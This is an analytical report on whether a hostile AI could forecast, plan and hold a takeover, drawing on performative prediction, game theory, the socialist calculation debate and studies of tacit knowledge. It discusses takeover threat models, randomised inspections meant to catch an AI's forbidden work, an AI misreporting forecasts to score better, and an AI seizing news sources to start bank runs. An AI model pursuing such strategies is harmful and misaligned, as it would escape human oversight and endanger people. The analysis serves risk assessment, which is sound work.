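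Reeves and Alexander disagree more about forecasting than about AI in general. Reeves expects AI to eventually become "wildly superhuman" at most things except forecasting. He criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for treating forecasting as typical of what AI can do. An AI that predicts elections no better than humans could still be much better than them at writing software or designing weapons.

AI forecasters are also faster. De Neufville says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One bot read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. An AI no more accurate than a superforecaster could still examine thousands of possible plans in the time a human team needs for one. For now, companies sell AI forecasters to the public, so people can use them too.

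### What short tests cannot show

So far, these tournaments have shown only how well AI forecasts the near future. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but a ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036. Simply asking a current model about past events doesn't solve this, because its training data probably includes what happened. The tournaments that Metaculus reviews in *AI forecasting in 2026* avoid that problem by asking about the future, but this limits them to questions that can be answered within a few months.

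Accuracy on short-term questions is also an unreliable guide to accuracy over several years, because many short-term questions are nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent. A forecaster does well on such questions mainly by knowing the current situation and expecting it to continue. Outcomes several years away depend more on events that have not begun and decisions that nobody has made. In Tetlock's first study, human accuracy fell towards chance over that range. Nobody knows whether AI accuracy falls more slowly, though this matters most for strategic foresight.

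Tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen, but a planner also needs to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before he wrote and found that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

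Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Voters often turn against a governing party when the economy is bad, so a forecaster might be right that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins, even though the opposition's victory would not cause it. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to measure whether AI can tell causes from signs. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times from that point, which nobody can do with a real country. These tests will show whether AI systems can make this distinction at all, but the game's rules are much simpler than those of politics.

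Finally, a planner has to work out which questions to ask, a skill that forecasting tournaments don't test because the organisers choose the questions. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems that tried to write forecasting questions on complex topics assumed data that did not exist and missed the relevant political context. A plan that runs for years can fail because of a rival or an accident that the planner never thought to ask about.

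## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

Reflexivity occurs when a prediction, or an action based on it, changes the thing predicted. People who enter forecasting tournaments rarely affect the events they forecast. But a planner acts on forecasts, and other people respond to those actions, sometimes in ways that make the forecasts wrong.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. The bank cannot turn all its assets into cash at once, so it fails within two days. It would have survived for years if nobody had believed the rumour, yet anyone who had predicted the failure could claim to have been right. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

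Merton also mentioned the opposite case, a prediction that defeats itself. A forecast that a disease will spread widely, for example, can lead to public health measures that stop the spread. The forecast then looks wrong, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the measures.

Prediction is harder still when two clever people are trying to predict each other. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty sees him go and can follow in a special train. Each man can get off at Dover or at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and if they choose the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Holmes should choose Canterbury if Moriarty expects him at Dover. But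 Moriarty can work that out and go to Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on forever. Thinking harder does not help either of them, because each can repeat the other's reasoning.

### Forecasts that come true once announced

In 1928 Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that falsify it. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election polls showed that his conclusion does not follow, because a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction and announce a figure that the reaction will make correct.

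Suppose a candidate would win 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 adds 0.4 points to the candidate's share. If P is the forecast, the result is

56 + 0.4 × (P − 50)

If a pollster announces that a candidate will get 56 per cent of the vote, the candidate will get 58.4. If the pollster announces 58.4 instead, the candidate will get 59.4, so the forecast is closer but still wrong. If the pollster announces 60, the candidate will get 60 and the forecast comes true.

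A forecast of this kind exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A vote share must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 100 cannot be too low. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the error must therefore be zero at some point in that range. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general version of this argument that also covers several quantities at once.

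The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing how people will respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this includes knowing how much they will believe the forecast. If voters in the example were only half as responsive as the pollster thought, announcing 60 per cent would produce a result of 58, and the correct announcement would be 57.5. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, however, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

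### When the response jumps

Continuity often fails in practice because institutions act on thresholds. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70 per cent, and some students have a 60 per cent chance without help and an 80 per cent chance with it. The school's model cannot give these students an accurate forecast, because any forecast below 70 per cent gets them help and raises their chance to 80, while any forecast of 70 or more leaves them without help and their chance at 60.

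Random forecasts can get around this. If the model gives half the students 69.9 per cent and the other half 70 per cent, the first half get help and the second half do not. Overall, 70 per cent graduate, so the forecasts look right when rounded to the nearest whole number. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always achieve this kind of accuracy, however abruptly people respond. The forecaster does not need to know the response in advance and can learn from the results of earlier forecasts. Some of the paper's methods stay calibrated in the long run even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

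This is less useful to a planner than it sounds, because the methods need many repeated cases and a takeover might be attempted only once. A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. Accuracy may even be the wrong aim, since *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes making accurate predictions from influencing what happens. A school that cares about its students should prefer the 60 per cent forecast, which is wrong but gets all of them help.

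### Models that change their own data

A planner who learns from past behaviour faces a related problem, which the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. How people behave depends partly on the policies they expect, so a statistical model fitted under one policy may fail under another, even if it has forecast well until then. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have hoped to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit to employment can disappear. Many economists responded to this argument, called the Lucas critique, by trying to model people's aims and constraints, which they hoped would change less than behaviour when policy changed.

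The Lucas critique applies strongly to a hostile AI. The AI's data on how banks, governments and armies behave would come from a time when they were not resisting an AI takeover, and they might behave quite differently once they knew about the attempt. The critique does not apply to facts that don't depend on expectations, such as how much electricity a factory needs. A better model of people's aims would also remove some of the uncertainty.

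Machine learning researchers call the same problem performative prediction. Perdomo and three colleagues set out the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Its central idea is that each model produces its own pattern of data once people start using it. If developers then retrain the model on the new data, people's behaviour changes again. In the school example, a model retrained every year could alternate between forecasts of 60 and 80 per cent forever.

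A model is stable if no alternative would do better on the data that the model itself produces, so its developers have no apparent reason to change it. But a different model would produce different data and might be far more accurate on that data. In an extreme example from Perdomo, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50 per cent and a number just above it will be right on average. This strategy is stable, but its Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who announces 100 per cent makes the event happen 99 per cent of the time and scores 0.01. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic had already shown in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that methods for finding a stable model can lead to the worst one available.

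An AI rewarded only for accuracy would therefore have a reason to make the world more predictable, and might also have a reason to misreport its beliefs. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls a forecast a fixed point if an AI would still believe it after announcing it. In Perdomo's example, the forecast of 100 per cent is not a fixed point, because an AI that understood its influence would believe 99 per cent after announcing it. The AI would still announce 100 per cent because that forecast gets the best score.

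### Why randomness protects Holmes

John von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the Holmes problem in their book on game theory, using numbers for how good each outcome is for Moriarty. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces them:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

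Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes and −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent. He scores 0 if Holmes avoids him but is still in England. Holmes wants Moriarty's score as low as possible.

If Holmes always made the same choice, Moriarty could learn the habit and catch him every time. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* makes the same point about rock–paper–scissors, where an opponent can exploit any pattern. Holmes should therefore choose at random, with probabilities that make the two stations equally good for Moriarty. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability p, Moriarty expects 100p from going to Dover and 100 − 150p from getting off at Canterbury. Both equal 40 when p is 0.4, so Holmes should go to Dover 40 per cent of the time and get off at Canterbury the other 60 per cent.

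Moriarty cannot average more than 40 against this strategy, even if he knows the probabilities, and no amount of intelligence or computing power would change that. He could do better only by learning the result of the random choice itself.

Randomising does not make Holmes safe, though. Moriarty's best strategy is to go to Dover 60 per cent of the time, which gives him a 48 per cent chance of killing Holmes. Moriarty could raise this to 60 per cent by always getting off at Canterbury, but Holmes would then reach the Continent the other 40 per cent of the time. Randomising limits what an opponent gains from prediction but does not reduce the opponent's other advantages. If Moriarty had enough men to watch both stations, randomising would not help Holmes.

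People could use the same method against an AI. Suppose inspectors visit one of ten data centres each week. If they follow a fixed rota, an AI can plan forbidden work around their visits. If they choose by a fair draw each week, the centre where the work is done has a 90 per cent chance of going unvisited in any one week, but only about a 6 per cent chance of going unvisited for 26 weeks (0.9 to the power of 26). Better forecasting cannot improve those odds. The method works only if the AI cannot interfere with the draw and inspectors recognise the work when they see it, and it offers little protection against work that takes only a few days.

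### Acting on a forecast reveals it

Holmes could calculate the right probabilities because he knew what each outcome was worth to both players. Real opponents are often unsure of each other's aims. Foster and Young (2001) studied this uncertainty in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*. In their game, two players each show heads or tails every day. One wins a prize if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The prizes vary with the coins shown, and neither player knows how much the other values them.

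Suppose B seems to be alternating between heads and tails, so A expects tails next and plays tails to match. If B is equally good at forecasting, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. The players could avoid this by randomising, but a perfectly rational player randomises only when both choices look exactly equally good, which almost never happens when tastes are unknown and forecasts are based on past play.

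Foster and Young proved that in a class of such games at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. This holds even if the players care about the future and can gather evidence forever. The result assumes that both players are perfectly rational, so an AI facing people with fixed habits could do much better. An outside observer can also sometimes predict the players' average behaviour, even when the players cannot predict each other.

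### How far does this limit a hostile planner?

An AI can keep its forecasts secret so that publishing them doesn't change what happens, but acting on them still can. A plan that takes months or years usually requires many actions, such as buying equipment, recruiting people or breaking into computers, and each can give rivals evidence of what the AI expects and wants. They may then change passwords, move forces or switch off machines. A plan with one decisive move is less exposed, though the AI still has to prepare that move without anyone noticing and get it right the first time.

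Trading on good forecasts in a prediction market can quickly remove the opportunity to profit from them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of an AI forecasting company in 2026, who said his bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Alexander asked whether he could repeat that roughly 57,000-fold gain, which would have made him one of the richest people in the world. The founder said no, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and rivals with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

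The bot's forecasts may have stayed as accurate as before. A trader profits only when the market price is wrong, and each bet pushes the price towards the trader's forecast. Other traders can then see the new price. According to Alexander, people who find a mispriced market can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the opportunity disappears. The bot had an advantage because it could search hundreds of markets every week. Alexander believes the founder, but traders who lost money had less reason to tell him, so the story is poor evidence of what a typical bot can earn.

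*Collective motion of predictive swarms* reports a similar pattern in a simulation where agents compete for a resource. A few agents that predicted the future did better than a crowd that simply moved towards more of the resource, and they gained more as their predictions improved. When most of the agents could predict, however, the more predictive ones got less of the resource, and the system seldom settled down. If the same is true of human affairs, an AI's foresight will be most useful when its rivals have nothing comparable. But the simulated agents were much simpler than companies or governments, and they could not use an early lead to shut the others out.

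A hostile AI could benefit from a success it could not repeat. The founder did not need to repeat his success to keep the $2 million, and an AI could spend such a sum on computers or on people's help. Diminishing returns limit how much an AI can take from one market, but a takeover might need only one large success that rivals could not reverse.

A forecaster with power can also exploit reflexivity by choosing which prediction comes true. Suppose a bank can repay at most 20 per cent of its deposits at once, and depositors withdraw their money only if they expect withdrawals to exceed that limit. If depositors believe a forecast that nobody will withdraw, it comes true, and so does a forecast that everybody will. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". In a group made up almost entirely of trackers, the main obstacle to making a forecast come true is getting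 people to believe it. An AI that controlled trusted news sources could start a bank run without predicting what any particular depositor would do.

This kind of power is much weaker among what Palacio-Vera calls "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam, for instance, help to prevent the jam. Governments can also weaken this power by making people less dependent on what others do. Deposit insurance, which the United States introduced nationally in 1933, gives insured depositors little reason to join a bank run. Governments and central banks can steer expectations too, such as by promising to lend to a threatened bank. They often start with more public trust than an unknown AI would have, but they would lose much of that advantage if people came to rely on the AI for their news and forecasts.

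## Can a central planner gather knowledge that is scattered among many people?

Economists have argued for a century about whether one planner could run a whole economy. This socialist calculation debate is the main source of the claim that dispersed knowledge limits any central decision-maker.

Opponents of central planning made two separate arguments, that the planner would have too much to calculate and that the planner would never have the facts needed for the calculation. More computing power helps with the calculation but does not by itself provide the facts.

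### Too many equations

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not use its resources sensibly. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells raw materials and machines, so they have no market prices. A private builder choosing between copper and steel pipes for a hospital can compare their prices, which reflect what other people would pay for the same metal. A state planner has no such prices and cannot tell which choice is more wasteful.

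Defenders of socialism replied that the state could calculate the prices. Economists had already shown that the right prices are the solution to a large set of equations setting supply equal to demand for every good. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that the state could find the prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand.

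In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that he would now answer Hayek and Robbins with "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. But he conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to leave those to the market.

### Facts that are never in one place

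Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that someone who had all the relevant facts could work out the best use of resources by logic alone, but that the facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". Faster computers do not solve this problem. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flats are free this week. Statistics leave out most of this knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location. The facts also change every day. Hayek thought that goods keep flowing only because people constantly adjust, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver.

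Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Companies then use less tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise. Hardly any of these companies need to know that a mine has closed.

A planner could get some local knowledge by asking for it. The shipper, for example, could report the empty space. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holder cannot fully put it into words, like a baker's feel for when dough is ready. Some knowledge does not exist until people have to make a choice. A canning company may not know how much tin it could do without until a price rise makes its engineers look for savings. According to Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Hayek went further than Mises by arguing that planners would lack the information they needed even if everyone had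 good incentives.

An AI with access to shipping records could find the half-empty steamers itself. Learning the baker's skill would be harder. To discover how much less tin the canning companies could use, the AI would have to simulate their engineers' search for savings or raise the price of tin and see what happened.

### What it would cost to optimise an economy

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long a computer would take to plan the Soviet economy. He assumed that the planners would use linear programming, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich's technique for getting the most out of limited resources. The planners list the resources available and, for each product, the ingredients and labour needed to make it and the value they place on it. The computer then looks for the quantities of each product that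 would give the greatest total value without exceeding those resources.

With the best methods Shalizi knew of, the number of arithmetic steps is at most roughly proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, such as the supply of steel, and ε is the error the planners will accept. If n and m both grow a thousandfold, the number of steps grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion.

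The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two products. With only a thousand locations, the planner has to choose 12 billion quantities, and the calculation would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

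Shalizi considered several ways to make planning easier. Accepting a less accurate plan saves little computing time, because the time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Calculating the best prices and letting firms trade at them was no easier, as far as anyone knew. Planners could also divide the economy into parts and optimise each one separately, but each part would then behave much like a firm, and the planners would still need something like a market to coordinate them.

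The thousand years is an estimate for one family of methods on one desktop computer, so it does not establish a permanent limit. A large data centre has far more than a thousand times the computing power of a 2012 desktop, which would cut the time to less than a year if the work could be shared perfectly among its processors. Shalizi doubts that it could, because the parts of an economy depend on one another. His formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the 10,000th unit of a product costs as much to make as the first. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it carries one passenger. Fixed costs like these make the best plan much harder to find, and no general method finds it quickly.

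The computer scientist Paul Cockshott had been more hopeful about planning by computer in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi replied that Cockshott had solved an easier problem. Cockshott's method starts with set production targets and one fixed recipe for each product, then adds up the resources required. But planners first have to decide what to produce and which recipes to use, which is most of the work.

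### What the 2026 algorithm changes

The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. An algorithm is polynomial if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Researchers had known polynomial algorithms for linear programming for decades. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of steps in those methods could grow with the number of digits in the data, even if the number of products and constraints stayed the same. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of digits.

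This is a major result in mathematics, but it deals with the least troublesome part of a planner's calculation. In Shalizi's formula, reducing the acceptable error from 1 per cent to a millionth of a per cent makes the calculation only four times as long, while planning for a thousand times as many products makes it 30 billion times as long. A polynomial algorithm can also be very slow. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes an earlier running-time guarantee, for a different method of linear programming, that included a term raised to the power of 30. Twelve million to the power of 30 has 213 digits. Such guarantees cover the worst case, and real programs are usually much faster, so a better guarantee may make little difference in practice.

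Even an instant algorithm would need data and a goal. Three weeks before the result, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that people were running out of real-world problems that need a dramatically faster algorithm. If he is right, Hayek's argument about knowledge now matters more than the older argument about solving equations.

Setting the goal is also difficult, because before the computer can start, someone has to decide how many towels are worth one nappy, and make similar decisions for every product in every place. Shalizi points out that a dictator could not have real preferences about billions of quantities, and that voters could judge only a brief summary of the plan. Companies mostly avoid this difficulty because their aim, making money, is much simpler, and they can look up what other people will pay. Shalizi later accepted that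 aims other than profit could be just as clear.

### How AI could move control to the centre

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI could weaken Hayek's objection too. They use a mathematical model of who should own a business's assets, and one of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers.

No contract can cover everything that might happen to a café, so its owner decides what to do in situations the contract leaves out. The headquarters and the managers first agree on who will own each café. They then decide how much effort to put into things like learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to how much each contributes to the business, alone and in combination with the others. Owning a café gives a manager something to fall back on if negotiations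 with headquarters fail, and so a stronger reason to make an effort.

The advantage of central ownership is coordination. Let λ be the factor by which running both cafés together increases the return on a manager's effort, compared with running just one of them with headquarters. Let α be the fraction of the return from one café that the manager could still get without headquarters. When the proceeds are divided, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive under central ownership, so central ownership is better whenever

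λ > 1 + 3α

For example, if a manager could get 20 per cent of the return on their own, central ownership is better when coordination increases the return by more than 60 per cent. A smaller increase may also be enough, because the formula leaves out the extra effort that headquarters makes.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection by assuming that each manager has local knowledge that nobody else can own, and that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but reaches a deal with only one manager, it can use only that manager's café. Central ownership then gives headquarters no more incentive than local ownership does and gives the managers less, so local ownership is always better.

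AI changes the result by turning local knowledge into data that can be copied. Sales records might show what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and recordings of experienced staff might capture some of their tacit knowledge. If headquarters can own this data along with the cafés, the original condition holds again, and central ownership can be better.

AI also increases the amount of information that headquarters can handle. Suppose there are N similar cafés and headquarters can process information from only K of them. Central ownership is then better whenever

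λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 20 per cent, coordination would have to increase the return twelvefold if headquarters could track only ten cafés, but by just over 20 per cent if it could track all 100.

Retailing provides some evidence of this shift. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of this happened before modern AI, and mergers also made retailers larger. Walmart is also a poor model of a planned economy, because it buys goods and hires workers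 at market prices and loses customers to competitors when it plans badly.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. AI systems learn less about rare situations because there is little data on them, and local managers can respond faster when conditions change quickly. AI can also spread knowledge outwards, for example by giving the owner of a single café the expertise of a large chain. They still expect much more centralisation overall if AI matches humans at all mental work.

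### People who hide what they know

Managers in the café model have no chance to lie, but people in a real planned economy often have good reasons to. Suppose a factory can make 100 tractors a month, and its manager earns a bonus for exceeding the target. If planners base the target on the capacity the manager reports, the manager has an incentive to report only 80. Shalizi thinks there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners about what they have and what they can do.

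Accurate measurement can still produce bad results if people work to satisfy the measure. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, notes that a factory judged by the number of items it produced was better off making ten million defective ones than slightly fewer excellent ones. A talk published by the online magazine Edge describes a similar problem in modern companies, where many people try to manipulate how they are measured, as when website owners game Google's search rankings.

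An AI could catch some of this, because the factory's electricity use, steel deliveries and satellite pictures of its yard would make it hard to hide a fifth of its capacity. Economists have also designed rules that reward honesty. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. But their bids reveal something only if they are spending money they would rather keep. This returns to a form of Mises's point about ownership, because prices are informative when people bear the cost of their own choices.

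A planner can also read market prices without asking anyone for information, and a hostile AI could do this as easily as a company can. Prices are less helpful for planning years ahead because, as Lange observed, they reflect present conditions, which large investments change. For instance, before the television industry existed, there was no demand for television sets that a planner could have used to judge whether to build the industry.

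### Does the argument apply to takeover?

Seizing power is a much narrower task than running an economy well. Shalizi says planning is entirely possible if the planners have good data, a clear goal and a sufficiently limited problem. A takeover has a clear goal, and it might require control of only a few things, such as data centres, communications, weapons and key officials. An AI could attempt this without the detailed knowledge of prices and stocks that planning an economy requires.

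The AI would have more trouble getting good data. The local knowledge that matters in a takeover includes which officers would refuse an order, which technicians can restore a power supply by hand and which guards ignore the rules. Much of this is not in any database, and people who suspected an attack would hide more of it. Dispersed knowledge can therefore make a takeover riskier, but the thousand-year calculation is irrelevant to this stage.

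An AI that had seized power would have a larger problem keeping it. Its computers would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips. Chip factories, in turn, need specialised machines and very pure chemicals from many suppliers. Hayek noted that even a highly mechanised factory depends on other businesses for things such as roof tiles and stationery. *Book Review* describes how Soviet factories otherwise in good order could stand idle because they lacked a single input.

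The strongest argument from dispersed knowledge is therefore about what happens after a takeover. If the AI killed the people who run these supply chains, it would lose whatever they knew but had never written down, along with the prices their trading produced. If it kept them alive but under threat, they could strike, sabotage equipment or send false reports. The AI would have to replace thousands of everyday workarounds while its hardware wore out, and a failure at an obscure supplier could stop chip production.

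Defenders of takeover scenarios can reasonably reply that an AI could control only the government and a few industries and leave the rest of the economy running. Armies that seize power usually let farms and shops carry on much as before. Shalizi says his objections do not apply to intervening in existing markets and firms, and gives central banks as an example of planners that set only certain prices. In *Central planning is intractable*, a LessWrong discussion of Shalizi's essay, one commenter thought a powerful AI could almost certainly find something better to do than piggyback on the human financial system. But the AI may not need anything better if it only aims to stay in power while it builds a replacement.

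An AI that no longer cared about human consumers could also manage with a much simpler economy. If it needed 12,000 products at each of a thousand locations, it would have to plan 12 million quantities, the problem that Shalizi's imaginary computer solves in one second. The figure of 12,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how few products an industry that makes its own chips and power stations would need. The AI would still need to know what its own goals required, but it would not have to reconcile the preferences of millions of people.

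An AI could also work as many copies instead of a single central planner. Amodei's imagined country of 50 million geniuses could put a copy in every factory and port, where each would have local knowledge and could act on it immediately. The copies could even use prices to trade with one another. If they all had the same aims, they would have less reason than Soviet managers to lie about their stocks. Hayek's argument for decentralised decisions does not require the decision-makers on the spot to be human. But each copy would still have to learn its job, and identical training would not guarantee that the copies stayed loyal to a common plan.

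The protection that dispersed knowledge gives people depends heavily on when a takeover happens. An AI that attacked while human workers still ran the mines, power stations and chip factories would need their cooperation for years afterwards. One that waited until machines did most of this work could already have the necessary knowledge. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, companies have an ordinary commercial reason to transfer that knowledge to AI systems, so a hostile AI might get it without stealing it.

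## How can an AI acquire skill and local knowledge in practice?

How easily an AI could acquire workers' knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but cannot describe the face well enough for a stranger to do the same.

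People use the phrase "tacit knowledge" for several things that an AI would have to learn in different ways. Bodily skill, such as a welder's sense of how fast to move the torch, comes only with practice. Workplace practice includes whatever experienced staff do that isn't in the manual, such as ignoring a particular warning light. They could explain most of it but rarely have a reason to. There are also facts that nobody has written down, such as that a back door sticks. An AI could learn such a fact by asking one question, if it knew there was something to ask.

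### Can missing skill hold back a technology?

The best-known argument that skill can be lost concerns nuclear weapons. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing these weapons takes judgement, which designers acquire from experienced colleagues and from tests. They thought that if everyone stopped designing the weapons for long enough, that judgement would be lost and the weapons would to some extent be uninvented, even if the documents survived.

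Some of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that its physicists at first expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory, saying that designing a bomb was too simple a task. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

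The main challenge to the argument is that other countries later built bombs, some with little help from anyone experienced. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where the newer nuclear states found their workforce if they were not hiring former Soviet weapons scientists. If they trained their own people, the lack of tacit knowledge may have delayed them but did not stop them. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within about three years. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment did not test the skills needed to make one. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a country needs, including processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. This makes it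 hard to tell how much of any delay was due to missing skill.

### Help for beginners in the laboratory

Recent trials have tested whether AI can make up for a lack of practical experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work on a set of biology tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it.

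The trial had too few successes to measure precisely how AI affected completion. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks, but they came to see it as less helpful over the weeks. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the work looks like.

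AI helped beginners more clearly with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that AI helps most with knowledge that people can write down. The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since. It also tested beginners who had to work out what to ask, so it is weak evidence about what an AI could achieve by directing skilled technicians.

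### What happened when AI ran a shop

Running a small business depends more on local facts and workplace habits than on manual skill. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported in June that Claude was good at finding suppliers but made too many mistakes for the company to want to hire it.

By December, newer models and better tools had largely ended loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The inventory system now showed the AI what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell below cost. One of the most effective changes was making the AI check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, since a checklist records what an experienced shopkeeper would do out of habit.

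The AI still needed people to correct some of its decisions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The AI made both mistakes because it did not think to check rules that anyone can look up, not because it lacked tacit knowledge.

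Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the vending machine much better than AI. Petersson has a commercial interest in that view, but he also said that the company's newer ventures, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, were messier.

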